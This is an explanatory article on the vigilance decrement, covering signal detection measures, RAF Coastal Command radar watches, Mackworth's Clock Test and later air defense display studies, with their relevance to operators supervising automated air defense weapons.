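# The vigilance decrement, from wartime radar watches to automated air defense consoles

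## What a watch is and how detection is measured

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. They tend to miss more signals or respond to them more slowly. A radar operator or a ship's lookout, for example, watches a scene in which almost nothing is of interest and must report the occasional signal that appears without warning. Psychologists began to measure the decline systematically in the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth reproduced it in the laboratory with a device called the Clock Test. The same problem may now affect crews who monitor air defense systems that detect, classify and engage targets largely by themselves.

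A watch is a continuous spell of duty at a display or lookout post, and time on watch is the time since it began. Anything that appears on the display is an event. Events that the watchkeeper must report are signals, and the rest are non-signals. The event rate is the number of events per minute, and prevalence is the share of events that are signals. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend a laboratory task in which pictures follow one another on a screen. Nine in ten are non-signals, shown for 0.8 seconds each, and the rest are signals, shown for 1.12 seconds. That makes about 72 events a minute at a prevalence of 10%, or roughly seven signals a minute, whereas an air defense crew in peacetime may stand watch for months without one.

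Reviews differ on whether researchers agree about what "vigilance" means. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, see little disagreement and accept the dictionary definition, "alertly watchful". Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, find that researchers use the word interchangeably with arousal (how awake the body is), alertness (a general readiness to react) and sustained attention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, report the same confusion. For watchkeeping, it is useful to define vigilance narrowly as the state of being ready to notice and respond to rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. Hemmerich and colleagues compare driving down an empty highway, which calls for vigilance, with driving through a city at rush hour, which calls for sustained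 attention. By this comparison, a radar operator relies more on vigilance during a quiet night and more on sustained attention during a mass raid.

A watcher can be on duty and still not be watching. A lapse is a moment when the observer is not attending to the display and so cannot respond to anything on it. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, list distractions, wandering thoughts and sleep of a few seconds among the causes. (Sleep researchers often use the word differently, for any response slower than about half a second on a reaction-time test.)

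### Two curves and a cut-off

Every event ends in one of four ways. If it was a signal, the watcher either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If it was a non-signal, the watcher either reports it (a false alarm) or lets it pass (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-signals. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

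Percentage correct is a misleading measure of detection when signals are rare, because a watcher who never responds is still correct 98% of the time if 2% of events are signals.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, offers a better way to measure detection. It assumes that each event leaves the watcher with an impression of some strength, such as how bright a blip looked against the clutter around it. Signals leave stronger impressions on average, but the radar picture, the eye and the brain all fluctuate, so a real aircraft will sometimes make a weaker impression than a patch of rough sea. Plotting how often each strength occurs gives two bell-shaped curves, one for non-signals and another, further to the right, for signals. Where the curves overlap, an impression could have come from either kind of event, so the watcher can only choose a cut-off and report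 whatever exceeds it.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the peaks of the curves lie two standard deviations apart, the standard deviation being the usual measure of a curve's spread. With the cut-off half a standard deviation above the non-signal peak, 93% of signals exceed it (hits), and so do 31% of non-signals (false alarms). Moving the cut-off right lowers both percentages, and moving it left raises them. Hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the curves overlap less.

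So there are two things to measure. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

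The formulas for d′ and c follow from the positions of the two peaks and the cut-off. If the non-signal peak is at 0, the signal peak at d′ and the cut-off at k, the share of non-signals above the cut-off has a z of −k, and the share of signals above it has a z of d′ − k. Subtracting the first z from the second leaves d′. Halving their sum and changing the sign gives c, which is k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint. A positive c therefore means that the watcher demands a lot of evidence, and a negative c means that the watcher reports freely. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

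The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses two people in a memory test to show why sensitivity should be measured separately from response bias. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new items, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d′ is 2 for both because they differ only in bias, with the second person much readier to say yes.

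All this assumes that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and equally wide. If they are not, d′ will change with the watcher's willingness to report, and an analyst cannot detect the problem from hit and false-alarm rates alone.

### One loss of hits, several explanations

A watcher who reports 85% of signals and 2% of non-signals early in a watch has a d′ of about 3.1 and a c of about 0.5, since the z of 0.85 is 1.04 and the z of 0.02 is −2.05. If the hit rate later drops to 70% (z = 0.52), the false-alarm rate is needed to tell whether sensitivity has fallen, the criterion has become stricter, or both.

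If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 0.5%, d′ is still about 3.1 and c has risen to about 1.0. The watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but reports both less often. If the false-alarm rate is still 2%, d′ has fallen to about 2.6, and the watcher has become worse at telling the two apart.

In that second case c also rises, to about 0.8, although the watcher has not become more cautious. The cut-off is still about two standard deviations above the non-signal peak, but the signal curve has moved closer to that peak, which lowers the midpoint from which c is measured. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of caution unless false alarms have also fallen.

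Lapses of attention can also look like changes in sensitivity and caution. Suppose the watcher's eyesight and cut-off are unchanged, but for about 18% of the time the watcher is thinking of something else and reports nothing. Hits fall to 70%, and false alarms fall in the same proportion, to about 1.6%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.7 and a c of 0.8, as they would for a watcher with poorer eyesight and a stricter cut-off. Klein and Feltmate make the same point in general terms.

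| State of the watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 85% | 2% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Later, reporting less | 70% | 0.5% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Later, discriminating worse | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later, lapsing 18% of the time | 70% | 1.6% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The remedy depends on which change has occurred. Persuading people to report more readily may help a watcher who has grown cautious, but it will not help one who can no longer tell signals from the background. Researchers have argued since 1963 over which change usually causes the decrement.

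The argument has lasted so long partly because the numbers are small. At 20 events a minute and a prevalence of 2%, half an hour brings 12 signals and 588 non-signals, so a drop in hits from 85% to 70% amounts to about two signals. A watcher who has become more cautious would make about 3 false alarms in that half-hour, while one who discriminates worse would make about 12. Many vigilance tasks produce fewer false alarms than that, and some watchers make none, in which case the formulas fail because the z of zero is minus infinity. A common repair is to count half a false alarm instead of none. But as Skinner and Giesbrecht warn, a watcher who starts with no false alarms cannot go on to make fewer. If such a watcher becomes more cautious, hits fall while false alarms stay at zero, and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity.

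Two rates also cannot determine three or four unknowns, as Gyles and colleagues point out. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, addressed this problem by comparing whole curves from the first and last parts of a session. Such a curve plots the share of events that people report against signal strength, and is normally S-shaped. A stricter cut-off shifts the curve sideways, poorer sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because a person who is not attending will miss even the clearest signal.

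Reporting less is not always a fault, either. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research for the US research organization MITRE, sets out where the cut-off ought to be. The formula uses β, the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the non-signal curve at the cut-off. A watcher with a β of 10 reports an event only if the impression is at least ten times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal. The best value is

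β = [P(non-signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

where P stands for probability. At a prevalence of 2% the first fraction is 49. If the stakes on the two sides are equal, so that the second fraction is 1, the watcher should hold out for odds of 49 to 1. The watcher in the example began with a β of about 5, and the one who came to report less ended at about 24, which is closer to the ideal. But if the stakes on a signal are 49 times those on a non-signal, the best β is 1 and the same drift is in the wrong direction.

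### Finding, authorizing and stopping

In air defense, the stakes depend on which of broadly three jobs the operator has. The first is to find the target, as wartime radar operators did. The second is to authorize the shot in semi-automatic mode, where the machine finds and classifies a target but the weapon fires only if the operator agrees. The third is to stop a shot in automatic mode, where the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. The US Army's Patriot missile system has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode.

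US policy draws a similar line, classifying weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by their sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which need no further input once activated but which a person can override. The previous directive allowed such weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods. Still, it is safer to ask what the person at the console has to do than to rely on the official terms. People routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons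 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

| Job | Signal | Miss | False alarm | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | A hostile aircraft or missile on the display | The threat goes unreported | The operator reports clutter or a harmless aircraft | No report goes out |
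| Authorize the shot | A proposed target that really is hostile | The threat may get through | The weapon fires at a friendly or civil aircraft | The weapon holds its fire |
| Stop the shot | An engagement that the machine has got wrong | The weapon fires at a friendly or civil aircraft | The operator halts a correct engagement, and the threat may get through | The weapon fires |

The jobs differ in the last column. When the job is to authorize a launch, an operator who lapses or grows reluctant to act will let some threats through but will not shoot down a friendly aircraft. When the job is to stop a launch, the same lapse lets the machine's mistakes go ahead. Speed also matters more in that job, since noticing the error a second after launch may be no better than missing it.

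Stopping a mistaken shot also requires an unusual kind of detection. The console may display an alert for every engagement, so the operator need not search for a faint blip, but no alarm marks the engagement that is wrong. The rare signal is the machine's error, and the operator may have to recognize it from the same radar picture that led to the error. Most laboratory vigilance tasks are much more like finding a target, so applying their results to this job requires some care.

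The signal becomes rarer as the machine becomes more reliable. If the machine is wrong in one engagement out of 200, the odds are 199 to 1, before the operator looks at any evidence, that stopping a given shot would be a mistake. If the machine is ten times more reliable, the odds are 1,999 to 1. By Gawron's formula, if the stakes are unchanged, the operator should then require about ten times as much evidence before overruling the machine.

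## 1941 to 1950: RAF radar operators and the Clock Test

Psychologists first took up the problem because of radar operators in the patrol aircraft of RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines (U-boats) in the Atlantic and the Bay of Biscay. The operators' job was to find the target by watching the display of a radar called ASV, short for "air to surface vessel". According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), ASV disappointed the Command from the start because it made so few contacts with U-boats. In June 1941 the Command acquired an Operational Research Section, a group of scientists under the physicist Patrick Blackett who studied the records of patrols and attacks to learn how to use aircraft and equipment better.

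Crews had to find a U-boat before its lookouts saw them. The section analysed sightings up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40% of the U-boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them, and that another 20% showed only a periscope. The scientists estimated that a boat still partly visible, or only just under, was about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than 15 seconds. By day crews relied largely on their eyes, even after ASV became reliable. At night they needed radar to make the first contact, and then lit up the target with a searchlight or flares. If the operator noticed an echo late, the crew could lose the chance to attack.

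### A rare echo in a cluttered picture

ASV Mark III, which worked at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, reached the squadrons in the spring of 1943. According to the encyclopedia article *ASV Mark III radar*, a submarine appeared on the display as an arc at least 10 degrees wide, with its actual position somewhere near the middle. Any other large object at the same range produced a similar arc, which might overlap the submarine's, and in a moderate or rough sea the echoes of large waves nearby could hide the submarine altogether.

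The section's scientists also worked out how many U-boats a patrol ought to find. The expected number of detections, u, is

u = a × h × S × D

where a is the aircraft's speed, h the hours flown, S the width of the strip of sea that the crew effectively searches, and D the number of surfaced U-boats per unit of area. If a crew detected every U-boat within a range R on either side, S would be 2R. In practice it was smaller, because some boats dived in time and the crew missed others through inattention.

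A hypothetical example shows how long an operator might wait for a contact. An aircraft that flies at 120 miles an hour and effectively searches a strip 10 miles wide covers 1,200 square miles an hour. With one surfaced U-boat per 12,000 square miles, the crew can expect one contact in ten hours of searching, and an operator who takes half-hour watches can expect one in every twenty watches. In the early summer of 1943, about 60 U-boats a month actually passed through the Bay of Biscay, or two a day for the whole force to find.

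The ratio of S to 2R measured how efficiently crews searched, but a low ratio did not show what had gone wrong. Several of the causes the section identified were unrelated to attention. Its first comparison of detection ranges, in early 1942, showed that No. 502 Squadron's ASV sets performed much worse than those of other squadrons, and within six weeks the Command withdrew the squadron from operations for re-equipment. This was the only squadron properly trained for night work in the Bay, so without the comparison its poor results might easily have looked like the crews' fault.

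Some crews were also flying too high. Radar engineers had advised this on the theory that detection range increased with the square root of height. The section found that above roughly 500 to 1,000 feet the range grew much more slowly than that, while the unwanted echoes from the sea did spread with the square root of height. With ASV Mark II, there was therefore little to gain from flying above 2,000 feet. In the autumn of 1942, U-boats began to carry receivers that picked up ASV Mark II transmissions, giving their crews warning to dive.

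### Contacts by minute of the watch

The remaining problem was the operators, who sometimes spotted an echo late or missed it. One sign of this was that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than aircraft with small ones. The Air Ministry does not explain the difference, but a large crew could share the work at the display.

Early in 1944 the section tried to find out directly whether operators became less efficient during a watch. Nobody had a record of the echoes that operators had missed, so the scientists had only the contacts that operators reported, how far into the watch each contact came, and the lengths of the watches. They reasoned that if operators were equally efficient throughout, the number of contacts at any given minute of a watch should be proportional to the number of watches that lasted that long.

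Suppose that 200 watches lasted at least 15 minutes and that 100 of them were still going at 70 minutes. Operators who stayed equally efficient should make half as many contacts around the 70th minute as around the 15th. If they made only a quarter as many, their efficiency would have halved.

The section worked out the real figures separately for contacts with aircraft and with U-boats. In these figures, efficiency rose to a peak after about 15 minutes, then dropped quickly and stayed low from about 40 minutes onwards.

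This evidence is valuable because it comes from trained operators looking for real targets on operational flights. It depends on the assumption that targets were equally likely to come within range at any point in a watch. That is reasonable if operators changed over at arbitrary points in a patrol, but less so if a fresh operator tended to take over as the aircraft reached the most promising water, because contacts would then cluster early in the watch for reasons unconnected with attention. The Air Ministry describes the shape of the curve but does not give the number of contacts it is based on or the size of the drop, so it is hard to say how much detection declined late in a long watch.

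Psychologists at Cambridge had come to the same question separately. The Medical Research Council, which funded medical research for the British government, had a group at the university's psychological laboratory when war broke out. In 1943 two of its members, Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth, wrote a report for Coastal Command, "Preliminary notes on the optimum length of ASV Mark III watch". It remained unpublished. According to the MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946), so did most of the group's detailed wartime reports.

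According to the Air Ministry, both the Operational Research Section and the Cambridge scientists advised that a watch should never last more than half an hour. The Air Ministry attributes the Cambridge advice to the Council's Applied Psychology Unit, but the Council did not set up the unit until early 1944, so the advice may have come from the 1943 note or from work that followed it. Craik, the unit's first director, died in an accident in 1945.

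Coastal Command accepted the evidence but did not fully follow the recommendation. It introduced a drill in which crews changed radar operators every 45 minutes; the average watch had previously lasted well over an hour. On the section's curve, a 45-minute watch still included most of the decline and a few minutes of the low stretch that followed. The Air Ministry gives no reason for the compromise. Coastal Command may have considered that each change took an operator away from some other duty. Ten hours of searching required 20 spells at the display with half-hour watches, but only 13 or 14 with 45-minute watches. The ministry's account of the new drill does not compare contacts before and after, so the RAF's decision is evidence that the Command believed the scientists, but not that shorter watches found more submarines.

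In 1944, American psychologists studied how the length and repetition of spells at the radar display affected operators' efficiency. Their report, "Radar operator fatigue", was number 3334 in the series of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the US wartime agency for military science. Its authorship is uncertain. Mackworth's reference list gives I. H. Anderson as the author, while other writers have credited the psychologist Donald B. Lindsley.

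Lindsley certainly wrote the two radar chapters in the National Defense Research Committee's *Human Factors in Military Efficiency* (1946), a summary of American wartime work whose editor chose not to credit individual psychologists for their studies. Perhaps Lindsley led the work and Anderson wrote up this part of it. The summary chapter lists "desirable periods of scope observation" among the radar experiments' findings but gives no number of minutes. It also reports that continued work at the display did not harm operators' vision.

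The same American volume reports that performance also varied with the individual and with practice. In a study of night lookouts in an Atlantic convoy, the best could see a ship nearly four times as far away as the poorest, and a test of night vision did not account for the difference. Bombardiers who had completed their training reduced their average error by 1,000 to 1,500 feet after another 150 hours at a radar display. A commander who wanted more detections could therefore have considered selection and training as well as the length of watches.

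### The Clock Test

Patrol records could show when operators made contacts but not what they missed. To measure the misses, Mackworth needed a task in which the experimenter controlled every signal. He described one in an unpublished report in 1944 and in a journal paper in 1948, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*.

The apparatus looked like a clock with no numbers. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, jumping forward by the same short distance once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice that distance, and the participant, a member of the British armed forces, had to report this signal by pressing a key. In the main version of the test, participants kept watch for two hours without a break.

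Mackworth's schedule is usually described as 12 signals at irregular intervals over 20 minutes, followed by 10 minutes without signals, after which the series repeated. The gaps within the series ranged from 45 seconds to 5 minutes, so participants could not easily learn when to expect a signal. This schedule fits two differing accounts of the signal rate, Shalev's 12 in 20 minutes and the figure of about 12 per half-hour in io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*.

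The event rate was 60 a minute. The pointer made 1,800 jumps in a half-hour, of which 12 were signals, so the prevalence was about 0.7%, roughly a fifteenth of the prevalence in the modern task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend.

According to the figures usually quoted from the 1948 paper, participants missed about 16% of the signals in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half-hours. The last column of the table converts these percentages into numbers of missed signals.

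| Half-hour of the watch | Signals missed | Signals detected | Average number missed out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 84% | 1.9 |
| Second | 26% | 74% | 3.1 |
| Third | 27% | 73% | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 28% | 72% | 3.4 |

Almost all of the decline occurred between the first half-hour and the second. After that, participants got only slightly worse, and at the end of two hours they still detected nearly three-quarters of the signals. Shalev calls the decline drastic. The average participant missed a little more than one extra signal per half-hour. That is a small increase for one person, but it was consistent across the group, and a miss is serious if the signal is a submarine.

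Writers on vigilance often state that detection falls by 10 to 15 percent after 30 minutes. These figures broadly support that claim. Detections fell by 10 percentage points from the first half-hour to the second, which is 12% of the detections in the first half-hour, and by 12 points, or about 14%, from the first to the fourth. The range is therefore a fair summary of the whole two-hour session, but detection did not fall by another 10 to 15 percent in each further half-hour. Misses rose much more steeply, with participants missing about 60% more signals in the second half-hour than in the first. The range also describes a single task, with an unusually high rate of signals compared with a real patrol, so an air force could not apply it as a constant to other displays.

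The averages also don't show when the loss began. Participants could have started to miss more signals after 10 minutes or after 25 and still produced the same half-hour average. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972), a review for the US Office of Naval Research, covered 37 sets of experiments from the two decades after Mackworth's. Teichner criticised the whole field for commonly averaging results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, although most of the decline took place within the first 30. He put the end of the decline at about 35 minutes, which agrees fairly well with the 40 minutes or so that the RAF's operators took to reach their low level. However, Mackworth's half-hour averages could not have shown a rise like the one the RAF scientists found in the first quarter of an hour.

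Another of Teichner's objections concerns the 16% of signals that participants missed at the outset. Few experimenters of the period properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Without that measurement, it is impossible to tell how many of the early misses came from the ordinary difficulty of seeing a double jump and how many from a decline that had already started. If fresh participants could detect nearly every double jump, the true loss over the watch was much larger than 12 points.

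*Researches on the measurement of human performance* (Mackworth, 1950) describes the Clock Test alongside other tasks. In one, participants watched an imitation radar display for a faint echo. In another, they listened to a tone that sounded every 18 seconds and normally lasted two seconds, and had to report the occasional tone that lasted a quarter of a second longer. Detection declined in these tests too. The decline in the listening test is more informative because tired eyes could not explain it.

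### Conditions that changed the result

Mackworth then varied the conditions of the watch, most simply by adding a rest. Shalev reports that participants who worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then worked for another half-hour did as well in the second spell as in the first. This suited Coastal Command's problem, because two operators taking turns could in principle keep a rested operator at the display for a whole patrol. The result supports the half-hour limit the scientists had recommended more than the 45 minutes the Command adopted. It does not show how short the rest could have been and still restore performance.

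In another version, participants had a telephone beside them and expected to receive instructions on it during the two-hour watch. They received only one call, after an hour, in which they were urged to try harder, and their detection then improved sharply. Before the call, they had done worse than people who only watched the clock, presumably because part of their attention was on the telephone.

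The experiment does not show what caused the improvement. The call broke the monotony, showed the participants that somebody cared about the result, and ended the wait for a message. To separate the effect of the interruption from that of the encouragement, Mackworth would have needed another group that received a call about something irrelevant. Still, detection could recover within moments of a telephone call, so the participants had not lost their ability to see the signal. This is evidence that physical fatigue alone does not explain the decrement.

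A third group watched the clock and a second display, which showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenter had warned the participants to be especially alert from then on and to expect more signals. This made no difference to how well they detected signals. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of the purpose of a task does not relieve the decrement. One experiment with a pretended danger is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, but it suggests that briefing people before a watch is a poor substitute for changing something during the watch.

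Telling participants whether they had caught or missed each signal worked better, and their detection held up much better as a result. This feedback was difficult to provide on a patrol aircraft. The experimenter knew when the pointer had made a double jump, but nobody on board could tell the operator about a missed echo.

Benzedrine, an amphetamine, also improved detection throughout the session. Mackworth and a colleague, D. Russell Davis, tested it and similar drugs for all three armed services. In 1946 the MRC Applied Psychology Unit reported that their experiments had established the limits of the drugs' usefulness and led to accepted rules for administering them. A stimulant can postpone the decline over one watch, but the gain was short-term, and a patrol force had to keep watch day after day.

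### Mackworth's explanation

Mackworth looked for an explanation in the theory of conditioning, which dominated experimental psychology at the time. In a typical conditioning experiment, a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell because food follows it. If the bell keeps ringing but food no longer follows, the dog salivates less and less, a process known as extinction. The response returns after a rest, and a sudden noise or other distraction may bring it back at once.

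The psychologist Clark Hull explained part of this by reactive inhibition. He supposed that each response makes an animal slightly less inclined to repeat it, and that this effect builds up with repetition and wears off with rest. Teichner identifies reactive inhibition as the main basis of Mackworth's proposal.

The theory treats pressing the key in the Clock Test as a learned response to the double jump. While participants are learning the task, the experimenter confirms their correct responses, and this confirmation serves the same purpose as the food. The confirmation stops once the watch begins, so inhibition builds up and the response weakens. The theory fits several of the results. A half-hour's rest lets the inhibition wear off, the telephone call acts like the sudden noise, and telling participants their results restores the confirmation.

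Other results fit the theory less well. A dog that gets no more food will eventually stop salivating at the bell, but Mackworth's participants got only slightly worse after the first hour and kept detecting most of the signals. The theory also implies that frequent signals should speed up the decline, because each one calls for another unrewarded response, but later experimenters generally found that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. If a fresh event can revive the response, one might also expect the aircraft's entry into the danger zone to have revived it.

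Pressing a key also seems unlikely to have generated enough inhibition to matter, since participants did so no more than 12 times in half an hour. A defender of the theory might reply that the response that weakens is looking at the pointer, which people had to repeat or sustain for all 1,800 jumps. That could produce enough inhibition, but the explanation would then depend on looking, which Mackworth did not record, instead of the key presses, which he did.

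Over the next two decades, psychologists applied one major theory after another to the decline, and every one could account for it. Teichner took this as a sign of how little anyone understood the decline. A curve that falls quickly and then levels out is easy to fit, so finding one is weak evidence for a theory that predicts it. Results from changed conditions, such as the telephone call, are a harder test.

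### How the clock differed from a radar watch

The Clock Test was a good way to show that people can fail at an easy task merely because it lasts a long time. It had serious limitations as a model of an ASV watch, and these did not all bias the result in the same direction.

Signals were far too common in the Clock Test for it to match a search for U-boats. The test presented 24 an hour, 240 times as many as the operator in the earlier illustration, who could expect one U-boat in ten hours. Real operators also saw echoes from ships and other aircraft, so the difference in reportable signals would have been smaller. But if people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, as the later experiments suggest, the test made watching for U-boats look easier than it was.

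A double jump was over in an instant, so participants who were thinking of something else had no second chance to see it. An echo from a surfaced submarine could return on the display repeatedly as the aircraft approached, unless the submarine dived or the waves hid it. A lapse of a few seconds that counted as a miss on the clock might therefore only delay a contact in the air. The clock probably exaggerated the number of targets that an inattentive operator would miss altogether, and it could not measure the harm of noticing them late.

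The clock had a blank face and a signal that could not be mistaken for anything else, whereas the radar operator had to judge whether an arc was a submarine, a fishing boat or a large wave. Teichner noted that researchers had found declines most often in simple tasks, and that tasks with several kinds of target or a lot of irrelevant material on the display tended to be less susceptible. This suggests that the Clock Test would overstate the decline at a cluttered radar screen. However, the RAF's count of contacts showed that operators' efficiency fell within 40 minutes even on cluttered screens.

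People also had to follow the clock's moving pointer with their eyes. Teichner compared experiments that used moving or changing signals with experiments that used stationary ones, such as a spot of light, and found a greater decline with the moving or changing signals. With stationary signals, the loss came on quickly but was small. Teichner attributed this small loss to a decline in attention, and the additional loss with moving or changing signals to eye fatigue. If so, part of the decline on the clock came from following a pointer for two hours, which an operator looking for a new echo did not have to do. The listening test shows that eye fatigue cannot have been the whole cause, but it does not show how much of the decline on the clock was due to eye fatigue.

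Finally, Coastal Command's operators had done the job before, whereas in most of the experiments that Teichner reviewed, people had only a short practice with frequent signals and then took part in one or two sessions. At least two studies had found that people missed considerably fewer signals with practice. Teichner, who had been a participant in many such experiments, suspected that people also tried less hard each time they came back. Over a long tour of patrols, an operator might have improved with practice but also made less effort.

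## From the 1950s: whether the decline appears on working watches

Far more people watched quiet screens during the Cold War than had done so in Coastal Command. In the 1950s the United States and Canada built chains of early-warning radars across the north of the continent, and in 1958 the US Air Force began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. In SAGE's air defense centers, computers combined reports from many radars and showed the operators each aircraft as a symbol. On an ordinary shift nobody saw a Soviet bomber, but missing one could have been disastrous.

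The military funded much of the research on whether people could do such work. The US Office of Naval Research funded a symposium on vigilance in 1961, according to *The vigilance decrement*, and around the same time the Air Force had a contract with Jack Adams, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. In his final report on that contract, *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (1963), Adams pointed out that most experimenters were still imitating wartime radar. Their participants watched one place for a faint signal that soon vanished. Operators of a semi-automatic system had to watch many places, and the signal was often a letter or number that stayed on the screen for several seconds or until somebody dealt with it.

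### Aircraft symbols on a 22-inch screen

Adams and his colleagues simulated an air defense display by projecting a film onto the back of a glass screen 22 inches across. Each symbol stood for an aircraft crossing a 1,000-mile area, so the picture looked almost still. Every symbol carried the letter G. Now and then one G changed to an F for 20 seconds, and the participant had to report the change by pressing buttons on a panel. A session lasted three hours.

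In the first experiment, 24 people watched six symbols. Half only reported the change and the number of the aircraft. The other half also decided whether the symbol was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Signals came once a minute on average in one session and once every five minutes in another. In every condition participants detected at least 96% of the signals, with no downward trend, so Adams looked at how long they took to respond. At both signal rates, participants who only reported the change slowed down over the three hours, while those who also made a decision did not.

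A second experiment, with 60 people, compared six symbols with 36. With 36 symbols, people were slower from the start, but they did not slow down more as the session went on. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the slowing at about one second over three hours. Again only the people with the simple response slowed significantly, which Adams took as confirmation that making decisions keeps an operator alert. But Adams tested the trend in each group separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the groups directly. Adams reports a direct comparison only for the first experiment.

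To test what happens after the first day, twelve people did a three-hour session on nine consecutive days and a tenth after a week's rest, with six symbols and about one signal a minute. They slowed within sessions but got no worse from day to day. Another twelve did the same with 36 symbols. They took about three times as long as the first group to notice a change, improved until about the seventh day, and still slowed during most sessions. The week's rest made no difference to either group. Teichner suspected that people try less hard each time they return to such a task, but there was no sign of this over the ten sessions.

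Adams attributed the benefit of making decisions to arousal, arguing that mental activity stimulates the part of the brain stem that keeps a person awake and responsive. If so, other mental work should help too. In a further experiment, people watched four small number displays for two and a half hours. Those who also had to remember the last number each display had shown slowed as much as those who did not. Making the signals predictable did not help either. People slowed about equally whether signals came exactly every 220 seconds or at intervals from 15 seconds to 15 minutes.

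Across nine experiments, the average response time never rose by more than two seconds in a session, and it usually rose by less than one. Adams concluded that the decline was "no serious threat to most man-machine systems". He accepted that damaging declines occurred with the brief, faint signals of older radar and sonar, but he considered those displays part of an earlier technological era.

That conclusion depends heavily on the signal lasting 20 seconds. Participants with six symbols took about 2.4 seconds on average to respond, so if the F had vanished after two seconds, they would have missed many of the changes even when fresh. With a 20-second signal, a participant could also lose attention for ten seconds and still have time to respond. Adams's figures are reassuring for consoles on which signals persist and the operator has time to spare.

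### What an average response time can hide

A small rise in average response time might mean that every response is slightly slower, or that most are as quick as before and a few are very slow. Thackray and colleagues pointed to an experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein that showed the second pattern. Participants watched a grid of letters and numbers for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. In the most crowded condition, with the fewest signals, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds. The quickest responses did not slow, but the longest grew from 24 to 46 seconds. Lapses in attention would produce this pattern, because people respond promptly when they are attending and may take a long time when they are not.

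Howell's participants may have been so much slower than Adams's because they had to remember which symbols had been on the screen. Thackray and colleagues removed that requirement. They sat 48 male students at a copy of an air traffic control console for two hours. They asked the students to report any aircraft whose altitude changed to 999, and to think of this as a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect. Each signal stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

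The students missed one signal out of 1,920. Those who watched four or eight aircraft did not slow down reliably, but those who watched 16 did, mainly because their longest response times grew longer. Electrodes beside the eye recorded 34 episodes in which a student's eyes closed at least partly while a signal was waiting, for an average of 2.4 seconds. Of these episodes, 11% came in the first half-hour and 37% in the third half-hour. Afterwards the students rated themselves reasonably attentive and only slightly bored.

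| Experiment | Symbols | Session | Signals per hour | Change in average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, simple response | 6 or 36 | 3 hours | 12 | About 1 second slower |
| Howell, Johnston and Goldstein | 32 | 100 minutes | 36 | From 8 to 22 seconds |
| Thackray and colleagues | 4 or 8 | 2 hours | 20 | No significant change |
| Thackray and colleagues | 16 | 2 hours | 20 | Significantly slower; 7.6 seconds over the whole session |

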